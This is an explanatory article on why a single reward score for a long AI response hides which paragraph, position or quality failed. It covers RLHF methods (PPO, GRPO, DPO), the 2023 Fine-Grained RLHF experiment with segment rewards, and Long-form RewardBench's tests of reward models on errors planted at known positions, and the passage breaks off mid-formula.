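# What a single reward score hides about a long AI response

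## How a long response becomes one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, called the policy, and collect people's comparisons of its responses. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the policy so that its responses score well with the reward model. The reward model stands in for human judges because training needs scores for far more responses than people could read.

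The release of ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and the method is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest revision November 2026) places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program that checks a maths result or runs code replaces the reward model. Some recent recipes train separate specialist models and then merge them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. The recipes differ a good deal, but the feedback in RLHF is usually a single number for a complete response.

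A whole-response reward is a single number given to an entire response, whether that is a two-line reply or a six-paragraph medical answer. A developer could instead give a number to each sentence or paragraph, called a segment reward. Without segment rewards, training runs into the credit assignment problem of working out which parts of a response raised or lowered its reward.

### From a preference to a score

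First, a person, or sometimes another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The two responses and the label make a preference pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes collecting pairs quickly by having contractors rank four to nine whole responses to a prompt. Every pair within a ranking became a comparison, so four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors who labelled it agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy even as judgments of whole responses.

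The label records which response won, but not why or by how much. Some annotators give more detail, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for each response, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For Llama 2, Meta included the size of the gap between the two responses as an extra term in the training loss. It dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.

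Turning these pairs into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

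Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives a response the score $r_\phi(x, y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

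If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. A reward of 25 is therefore informative only when compared with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

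Two kinds of reward model are in use. A classifier reward model outputs a number without writing any text. Engineers build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write). A generative judge is a language model that writes its score, or its choice between two responses, as text. One influential judge prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The explanation may well identify a bad paragraph, but a training pipeline that uses only the verdict discards that information.

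Opinions on classifier reward models and generative judges have shifted less than one might expect. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter post from early 2024, raised the concern that generative judges would lose the fine gradations of a numerical score, but expected them to become just as good or better in the long run. Lambert's textbook still reports that they tend to trail classifier reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

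A classifier reward model can in principle produce a score after every word, so developers could watch the score as a response grows and look for where it drops. The Interconnects post tried something like this on one harmless sentence. "I love to" scored 2.17, "I love to walk" scored −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31. Nothing in the sentence explains these swings. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), training uses only the score at the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response. The scores at other positions, which were almost always negative in that work, are not valid. Developers therefore can't use an ordinary reward model's word-by-word scores to judge the parts of a response.

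### From a score to an update

The policy writes a response one token at a time, and an update makes each of those tokens more or less likely in future. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put the common training methods into one form. In simplified notation it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

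The policy has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it assigns to token $y_t$ given the prompt and the tokens before it. The response has $T$ tokens. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The update makes the token more likely if its weight $w_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect grows with the size of the weight. A judgement of paragraph four's quality can affect how the policy handles that paragraph only through the weights on its tokens. The methods differ mainly in how they set those weights.

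Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a reward at every token, and the reward model supplies only one for the whole response. By convention, engineers put that one on the last token:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t < T \\[2ex] r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t = T \end{cases}$$

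The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It reduces the reward as the policy drifts away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) defines the reward this way, *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes the same arrangement in existing open-source implementations, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies it to a different algorithm. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that every token except the last then receives only the KL term. That term measures how unusual a token is by the standards of the older model, so it can be the same for a wrong dose as for a right one.

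PPO spreads credit beyond the final token by training another network, the value model, to predict at each point in a response how much reward is still to come. The advantage is computed from the difference between what happened and what the value model predicted. In general, an advantage is how much better a response or segment scored than its comparison group, or than a prediction used in place of the group, and it sets the direction and size of the update. If the value model's prediction drops sharply after a sentence, the tokens of that sentence can receive a lower advantage than their neighbours, so PPO does produce different weights within one response. But the value model learns from the same whole-response rewards, so it has to learn from many finished responses that those with a bad dose tend to get low rewards.

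*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, names this as a difficulty: with a score on the last token only, it is hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory. The paper's answer was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's own experiments), the reward model scores each of them, and the advantage comes from a comparison inside the group:

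$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The score of response $i$ is $r_i$, and $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores around their mean. The token position $t$ appears only on the left of this equation, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant for mathematics with a score at the end of each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The advantage can then vary along the response, but this variant needs a reward model that can judge single steps.

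Both PPO and GRPO also clip the update for a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Clipping can make weights differ from token to token, but it depends on how much the policy has already changed, not on which sentence was good.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that PPO pursues, a high reward with a KL penalty, and solved for the policy that meets it best. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward in terms of that policy:

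$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

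$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the score of a response is now measured by how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the chosen response gets the same positive weight, and every token in the rejected response gets a negative weight of the same size. Wang and colleagues make the same observation.

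### One wrong dose in six paragraphs

Suppose a user asks how to take a prescription drug and the policy writes three six-paragraph answers. A grader marks every paragraph out of 5, and the reward for the whole response is the sum of those marks. Answer A is excellent apart from its fourth paragraph, which gives ten times the correct dose and scores zero. Answer B is a little plainer throughout and gets the dose right. Answer C is weaker than either.

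| Answer | Paragraph scores | Total | GRPO advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 0, 5, 5 | 25 | 0.58 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 25 | 0.58 |
| C | any six that add up to 19 | 19 | −1.15 |

The mean total is 23, so the answers stand at +2, +2 and −4 against it. The squares of those differences add up to 24. The sample standard deviation divides that sum by one less than the number of answers and takes the square root, which gives √12, or about 3.46, and dividing the three differences by 3.46 gives the last column. (Wang and colleagues define the standard deviation by dividing by the full number of answers. The advantages would then be 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, with the same tie at the top.)

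GRPO thus gives the tokens that state the tenfold dose a weight of 0.58, the same weight it gives the five good paragraphs around them. The change in probability will vary from token to token because the gradients do, but the weights don't distinguish the mistake from the good text. Similarly, if Answer C stated the correct dose in the middle of poor writing, the tokens for that dose would get a weight of −1.15, like the rest of the answer.

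The error lowers answer A's advantage, which would have been 0.97 if the fourth paragraph had scored 5 and brought the total to 30. But the reduction is the same for the five good paragraphs as for the bad one, and the advantage stays positive because the rest of the answer is so strong. Moving the wrong dose to the second paragraph would give scores of 5, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, with the same total of 25 and the same update.

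The other two methods do little better on these three answers. Under DPO, a labeller who compared total scores would choose A over C, and training would then raise the probability of all of A. PPO's value model might eventually learn to predict a low score after a wrong dose, but it would not learn that from these answers, because the one with the dangerous dose tied for the highest score.

The same arithmetic applies when the scores are for qualities instead of paragraphs. If one answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for style, and another gets 0.7 for all three, both add up to 2.1. Combining several scores into one is called scalarisation, and here it gives an inaccurate answer the same total as one that is decent on all three qualities. Dividing the totals by their standard deviation afterwards only rescales them, so it cannot recover the separate scores.

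These totals are artificial. A learned reward model scores the whole text and need not compute a sum or an average. Its training may lead it to lower the score far more for a dangerous dose than for a clumsy sentence. Experiments would also be needed to determine whether an error's position affects the scores of real reward models. The example shows only that many different responses can receive the same score, and that the score then provides no way to distinguish them during the update.

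A harsher reward model would not solve the credit problem either. If it gave answer A a 10 because of the dose, with B and C still at 25 and 19, the advantages would be −1.06 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.13 for C. The ranking would be much more sensible, but the policy would learn to avoid A's five good paragraphs as strongly as the bad one.

### What goes missing, and at which stage

A single score for a whole response can hide three things. It can hide which part failed, because the dose paragraph shares its score with the sound paragraphs around it. It can hide where the error is, which matters to a reader because a false statement near the start may undermine everything that builds on it, while the same statement in a closing aside may do little harm. It can also hide which quality failed, so a policy that receives a low score gets no information about whether its response was inaccurate,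 unhelpful or badly written.

The loss can happen at any of three stages: the label, the reward model or the update.

When OpenAI's contractors evaluated the finished InstructGPT models, they gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or broke a constraint in the instruction. The reward model's loss used only rankings of responses, so it included none of this detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the project put helpfulness to the user first during training, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under either priority, a labeller has to weigh these qualities against each other to produce a ranking, and no reward model can recover from the ranking alone how the labeller would have scored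 each of them.

A classifier reward model with a single output loses detail because it returns one score for the whole response, even if labellers marked every false sentence in it. A generative judge can write a paragraph-by-paragraph critique, but if the developers keep only the verdict, training doesn't use the detail in the critique.

During the policy update, GRPO's standard formula uses one score per response, and DPO's loss uses one label per pair of responses. A developer with reliable marks for all six paragraphs of the drug answer would need a different formula to use them separately. If the developer added the marks up first, the policy would receive a single score of 25 for all of answer A, including the wrong dose.

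## Marking each error in place: the Fine-Grained RLHF experiment of 2023

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on rewards for individual sentences and individual types of error, and compared them with policies trained on a whole-response reward. They applied their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, to GPT-2 large and T5-large, models from 2019 with fewer than a billion parameters each, so the size of any gain is a poor guide to what a developer would see today. The design still matters because later tests reuse parts of it and fill some of its gaps.

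### What the annotators marked

The main test was on question answering, with questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 (two people held the office that year). The policy received each question with relevant Wikipedia passages and wrote a short explanatory answer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, sampled one response from it for each of another 3,353 questions, and paid crowd workers to mark the errors. They named the resulting dataset QA-Feedback.

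Workers highlighted spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also listed passage sentences with information the response should have included, and found such omissions in three quarters of the responses. Each span could carry only one label, and irrelevance took priority, so a claim that was both off-topic and false counted only as off-topic. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence made up 76% of the marked spans, and factual errors made up the other 24%. Because of the priority rule, the 24% understates how often the model was wrong.

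Two workers independently marked 300 of the responses. They seldom chose the same start and end points for a span, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether a response was complete. Wu and colleagues chose the level of detail for each type of error based on this pattern of agreement. The percentages are not corrected for chance, which accounts for a fair part of them. Since 75% of responses were incomplete, two workers labelling at random at that rate would agree on completeness about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

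Marking up a response took about six minutes and cost about $1.65, whereas writing an answer from scratch had taken ASQA's annotators about 15 minutes. For the whole-response baseline, the same workers compared four responses to each question in all six possible pairs, which took about as long and cost about as much as marking up one response. Workers in both tasks could see a human-written reference answer, which probably made errors easier to spot than in ordinary use.

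A more recent study also suggests that detailed feedback takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to choose between pairs of long responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing alone took 419 seconds per pair. Choosing and also highlighting liked and disliked spans, with reasons, took 455 seconds, only 9% more, presumably because careful reading takes most of the time in either task. Agreement on the overall choice was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement on exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little because they had not asked annotators to mark every flaw, and one annotator may well endorse another's marks. That is reasonable for their purpose, but incomplete marking is a problem for anyone who wants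 to treat unmarked text as correct.

### Three reward models and one formula

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons, a score of +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factuality model does the same for every sentence and has the passages in its input. The completeness model gives the whole response a single number, and it learns from pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward for token $t$ combines all three:

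$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Reward model $k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x, y, j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at $T_j^k$, the position of the segment's last token, and 0 elsewhere, so each score arrives when its segment ends. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The final term is the usual KL penalty.

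The paper illustrates this with a two-sentence answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence, that water takes longer to boil there, is relevant but false, so its last token gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second sentence, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is relevant and true, so its last token gets 0.8, plus a completeness reward of 0.3, for a total of 1.1. The rewards for the two sentences add up to 0.9, and that sum alone doesn't show that the first sentence is false.

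PPO then turns these rewards into an advantage for each token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$, and each bracket measures a surprise, good or bad, relative to that prediction. The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ discount surprises that come later in the response. Errors before a token therefore don't reduce its credit, and surprises after it count less the further away they are. If $\gamma$ is 1, a surprise 20 tokens ahead counts for 36% of its full size with $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Wu and colleagues used for segment rewards, and for 82% with the 0.99 they used for the whole-response baseline. Segment rewards thus assign credit more precisely, but a good second sentence can still add to the credit of a false one before it.

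### Toxicity: the same total, paid out earlier

The cleaner of the two tests involves a single type of error. GPT-2 large continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences known to provoke toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a public classifier that gives a text $y$ a toxicity score $P(y)$ between 0 and 1. The whole-response version paid $1 - P(y)$ at the end. The segment version paid, after each sentence, the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

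$$R(y_j) = P(y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \ldots, y_j)$$

Suppose the score is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.7 after two and 0.6 after three. If an empty text scores zero, the rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so the second sentence receives nearly all the penalty. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving $-P(y)$, which here is −0.6. The whole-response reward would be 0.4. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both versions train the policy toward the same goal and differ only in when they give the reward.

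Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.081 with sentence rewards, 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.192 for the untrained model. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency on which lower is better, was 9.77 with sentence rewards, 11.75 with the whole-response reward and 9.58 for the untrained model. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with sentence rewards than with the whole-response reward.

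The result is good, but the experiment has limits. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of training settings for both versions and kept the best for each, so the two runs differ in the KL penalty ($\beta$ of 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the whole response) as well as in $\lambda$. They report that a weaker penalty tends to lower toxicity and raise perplexity, so the penalty may account for part of the toxicity gap, though it would not explain why perplexity was also lower. Perspective scores were used both to train the policies and to evaluate their toxicity. The responses were also limited to 48 tokens, or a couple of sentences, so the experiment is a poor test of long text.

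### Question answering: a decline inside an improvement

In the question-answering test, annotators compared the fine-grained policy with the one trained on overall preferences. Across 200 questions, they rated the fine-grained policy's response better in 61 cases (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The comparison on completeness is stronger evidence, with 39 wins and 19 losses, a split that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

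The scores by type of error are more revealing. In the table below, the relevance column gives the share of sub-sentences in which the relevance reward model found no error, and the factuality column gives the share of sentences in which the factuality reward model found none. The completeness column gives the completeness reward model's average score.

| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
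|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Trained on fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Training on overall preferences made the answers more factual and complete but less relevant, and a developer watching only the overall reward would have missed the loss of relevance. The reward models that produced the scores in this table were also used to train the fine-grained policy, so the table favors that policy. This bias does not explain the baseline's drop in relevance from 0.513 to 0.482, because the baseline was not trained with those reward models. Human annotators also found more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in the baseline's answers than in those of the model it started from.

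The reward model used to train the preference-based policy picked the response that people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The completeness model reached 70.9% with fewer than half as many training pairs (6,821 against 14,981). Wu and colleagues take this as support for their intuition that judging a long answer overall is more ambiguous than judging one defect. That may well be true, but the two figures come from different kinds of label. A program generated the completeness pairs by taking the workers' corrected answers and measuring how much of the same passage material each sampled response covered. Labels that follow a mechanical rule are often easier to predict than people's preferences.

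A reward model's accuracy is also an uncertain guide to how good a policy it will produce. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 policies of three sizes on QA-Feedback, using reward models of varying accuracy. Moderately accurate reward models, rather than the most accurate ones, produced the best policies. The experiment used reward models with accuracies between about 70% and 78% to judge the policies, so the finding is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason not to treat the gap between 57.2% and 70.9% as a measure of how much better the resulting policy should be.

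### What happens when one reward goes missing

Wu and colleagues also retrained the policy, leaving out one of the three rewards each time. The scores in this comparison come from the development questions, so they differ a little from those above.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
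| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Each reward limited a shortcut that another one encouraged. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied out large parts of the passages. Its answers grew by three quarters and its completeness score nearly tripled. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made things up, and its relevance score was the highest of the four.

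Smaller adjustments had the same effect. With the other weights fixed, raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut average length on the test questions from 99 to 75 and lowered factuality from 0.816 to 0.760. Reducing it to 0.2 raised length to 110 and factuality to 0.860. Factuality can improve when relevance counts for less because the task treats the passages as the standard of truth, so a sentence copied from one is correct almost by definition, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

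The conflict also appeared during training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Developers could see this only because they had separate scores to plot. Fine-Grained RLHF doesn't remove the conflict, since someone still has to choose the three weights, but it makes that choice explicit. Later work, such as *Bone Soups* (2025), has used QA-Feedback and its three reward models to test ways of balancing objectives.

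### Separating location from type of error

The human-written answers in QA-Feedback average about 65 words, roughly one paragraph, so the experiment doesn't show how segment rewards affect a six-paragraph answer. Rewards for whole paragraphs came only later, on much newer models.

A more basic gap in the design is that the two policies differed in several ways at once. The baseline policy learned from one score at the end of the response, while the fine-grained policy learned from three kinds of score, two of them given where errors occurred. The rewards were also based on different labels. The experiment lacked a policy trained on the sum of the same three scores, given at the end of the response. If that policy had matched the fine-grained one, the improvement over the baseline would be due to the separate reward models, not the location of the rewards.

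Two of the original authors helped run that comparison a year later. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions with citations, partly on ASQA. They rewarded a response for containing the expected facts, each sentence for having support in the passages it cited, and each citation for being useful. One version of the training gave each reward at the end of the response, sentence or citation it scored. The other gave the sum of the rewards at the last token. Models trained with in-place rewards did better on almost every measure and dataset. The gap was smaller for reinforcement learning with PPO than for rejection sampling, a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on the best of several sampled answers. In rejection sampling, in-place scores let the developers pick the best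 continuation after every sentence, which uses the location of each score more directly than PPO does.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original question-answering comparison on a current model. The closest studies, both from 2026, test the effect of marking where errors occur, using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, come closest to separating the two effects. Their tasks have several automatic checks, such as whether a database query runs and whether it returns the right result. To find the tokens that matter to a check, they run the policy over its finished response twice, with and without the information behind that check (an error message, say), and measure how far the predicted probabilities shift at each token. If $q_{k,t}$ is the shift at token $t$ for check $k$, and $\bar{q}_k$ is its average over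 the response, the token's advantage for that check is multiplied by

$$w_{k,t} = (1 - \alpha) + \alpha\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar{q}_k}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the advantage follows the shift. The weights average 1, so a response keeps the same total credit and only the placement changes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Policy and task | Rewards summed | Rewards normalised separately | Separate and placed |
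|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, database queries | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, database queries | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions with constraints | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions with constraints | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |

Placement added 0.7 to 1.6 points beyond the gain from separate rewards, and in three of the four rows it added more than separation did. These gains are modest, and only the 7B model's gain on database queries clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. Database queries are also very different from essays, because a single wrong symbol can decide a query's result.

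Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to answer in prose from reference documents. On a financial benchmark, wrong tokens made up 2.8% of an average response, so a penalty on the whole response falls almost entirely on text without errors. BALTO gives each wrong token an advantage of −1 and spreads an equal positive total over the tokens of correct claims. The comparison method was GRPO, with a reward equal to the share of claims that the same checker judged correct. BALTO raised the proportion of responses free of unsupported claims in all six pairings of model and benchmark, by 0.8 to 11 points, but informativeness fell in two. BALTO also drops GRPO's comparison within a group, so locating the errors is not quite the only difference between the methods.

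Rewards aimed at roughly the right part of a response can do more harm than a single score if they cover too much text or are out of balance. When Li and colleagues penalised the whole of a false claim instead of just the wrong words, the proportion of clean responses from the 8B model on the financial benchmark fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, well below the 91.7% achieved with a whole-response reward. When they gave every correct factual token a fixed +1, the figure dropped to 49.6%, and the answers became more informative but much less reliable. Wu and colleagues had similarly given each error-free sentence +1 in the 2023 experiment, but their relevance reward kept the policy from padding its answers.

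Published gains in this area also need to hold up when someone else retrains the models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for making models more accurate, including FactAlign, which adds sentence-level labels to its training loss. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from on a combined measure of factual precision and recall. When they retrained it on a smaller mix of data than the original, the score fell by 2.6 points, whereas the original paper had reported a gain of 24.8. That paper had also found no gain without the missing data, so the sentence-level labels were evidently not enough by themselves. Fine-Grained RLHF was not among the five methods, but one that rewarded supported claims produced nearly the same result as the Fine-Grained RLHF ablation. 36% of that policy's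 biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the prompt.

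## Planting an error at a known position: the Long-form RewardBench test

Unlike segment rewards, a single reward for the whole response doesn't require finding the faulty sentence. But it can discourage an error only if the error lowers the score, and that may depend on where the error is. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether position matters in *Long-form RewardBench* by planting errors at known positions in responses of up to 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words.

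### How the test works

Huang and colleagues took 100 instructions from their own benchmark, leaving out mathematics because an inserted error would break the chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of eight lengths to each instruction, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team then made two copies of each response, inserting false or harmful content into one and a similar but accurate or harmless passage at the same point in the other. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, and the harmful phrases came from a prepared list. A reward model passes if it ranks the sound copy higher. This produced 7,200 pairs.

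The sound insertion is the best feature of the design because it leaves the two copies differing in little but the truth or harmfulness of the inserted content. If only the faulty copy contained an inserted passage, a reward model could pass the test by penalising the clumsy join.

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the accuracy figure overstates how many errors a reward model detects. If it detects a share $q$ of the errors and guesses on the rest, its accuracy $a$ is

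$$a = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to detecting half the errors, and 60% to detecting one in five.

### Errors in the middle and errors at the end

The test covered one reward model of each kind. The generative judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the classifier was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1.

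GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It also did worse on errors in the middle of a response than on errors near the beginning or end. Huang and colleagues connect this to "lost in the middle", an earlier finding that language models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long input.

The classifier's accuracy held up much better with length, but it depended strongly on position and was highest for errors towards the end.

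In the drug example, the wrong dose was in the fourth of six paragraphs, where GPT-4o is bad at catching errors and the classifier is not at its best. A learned reward model, unlike a sum of paragraph marks, may well respond differently to the same error in the second paragraph and the sixth. The classifier is also less sensitive to early mistakes, which can matter most to readers.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dip in the middle in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*. They inserted errors into 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and prompted language models to list what was wrong. Of the nine models compared by position, six did worst on errors in the middle third and seven did best on errors in the final third. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7% on errors in the first third, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% in the last. None of these models was acting as a reward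 model, and most scored so low at every position that the differences between positions mean little, but Qwen3-14B's result resembles GPT-4o's.

### Why a classifier might favour the end

Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's bias comes from its training data. Both responses in a preference pair follow the same prompt, so the two texts the classifier compares begin identically and differ only later. The classifier may therefore learn to focus on the later part of its input.

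The team did not test this conjecture, but Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for part of it in *Lost in the Context*. They trained a classifier on a public set of preference pairs and then hid more and more of the prompt. Hiding 90% of the prompt's tokens reduced accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%. In their case studies, they also rewrote prompts so that a good response no longer fitted, and the rewards stayed relatively high. The classifier evidently paid little attention to what the user had asked.

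But neglecting the prompt is different from neglecting the first half of the response. Two responses to the same prompt usually diverge within a sentence or so, so ordinary preference pairs contain plenty of early differences for a classifier to learn from. The cause could also be that a classifier computes its score from the last token, and the text just before that token may have more influence. One could test this by training one classifier on pairs that differ only early in the response and another on pairs that differ only late, then testing both on responses with planted errors.

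Reward models do have other position biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the position of the correct answer in a list of options and reports deviations of 2 to 28% across positions, with some bias in every reward model it covers. One model, based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option, but the stronger models did not all favour later options. The order of options in a list is also different from the position of an error in an essay.

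### What the design leaves unclear

Two models are a small sample for describing two kinds of reward model. Both date from 2024, and GPT-4o scored lowest overall among the 22 models that Huang and colleagues list as top performers on their wider benchmark. GPT-4o also wrote the false statements it later had to detect, which might have made them easier or harder for it to recognise.

The length result has a complication of its own. The number of insertions grew with the length of the response:

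$$n_{\text{insert}} = \frac{l_{\text{resp}}}{1000}$$

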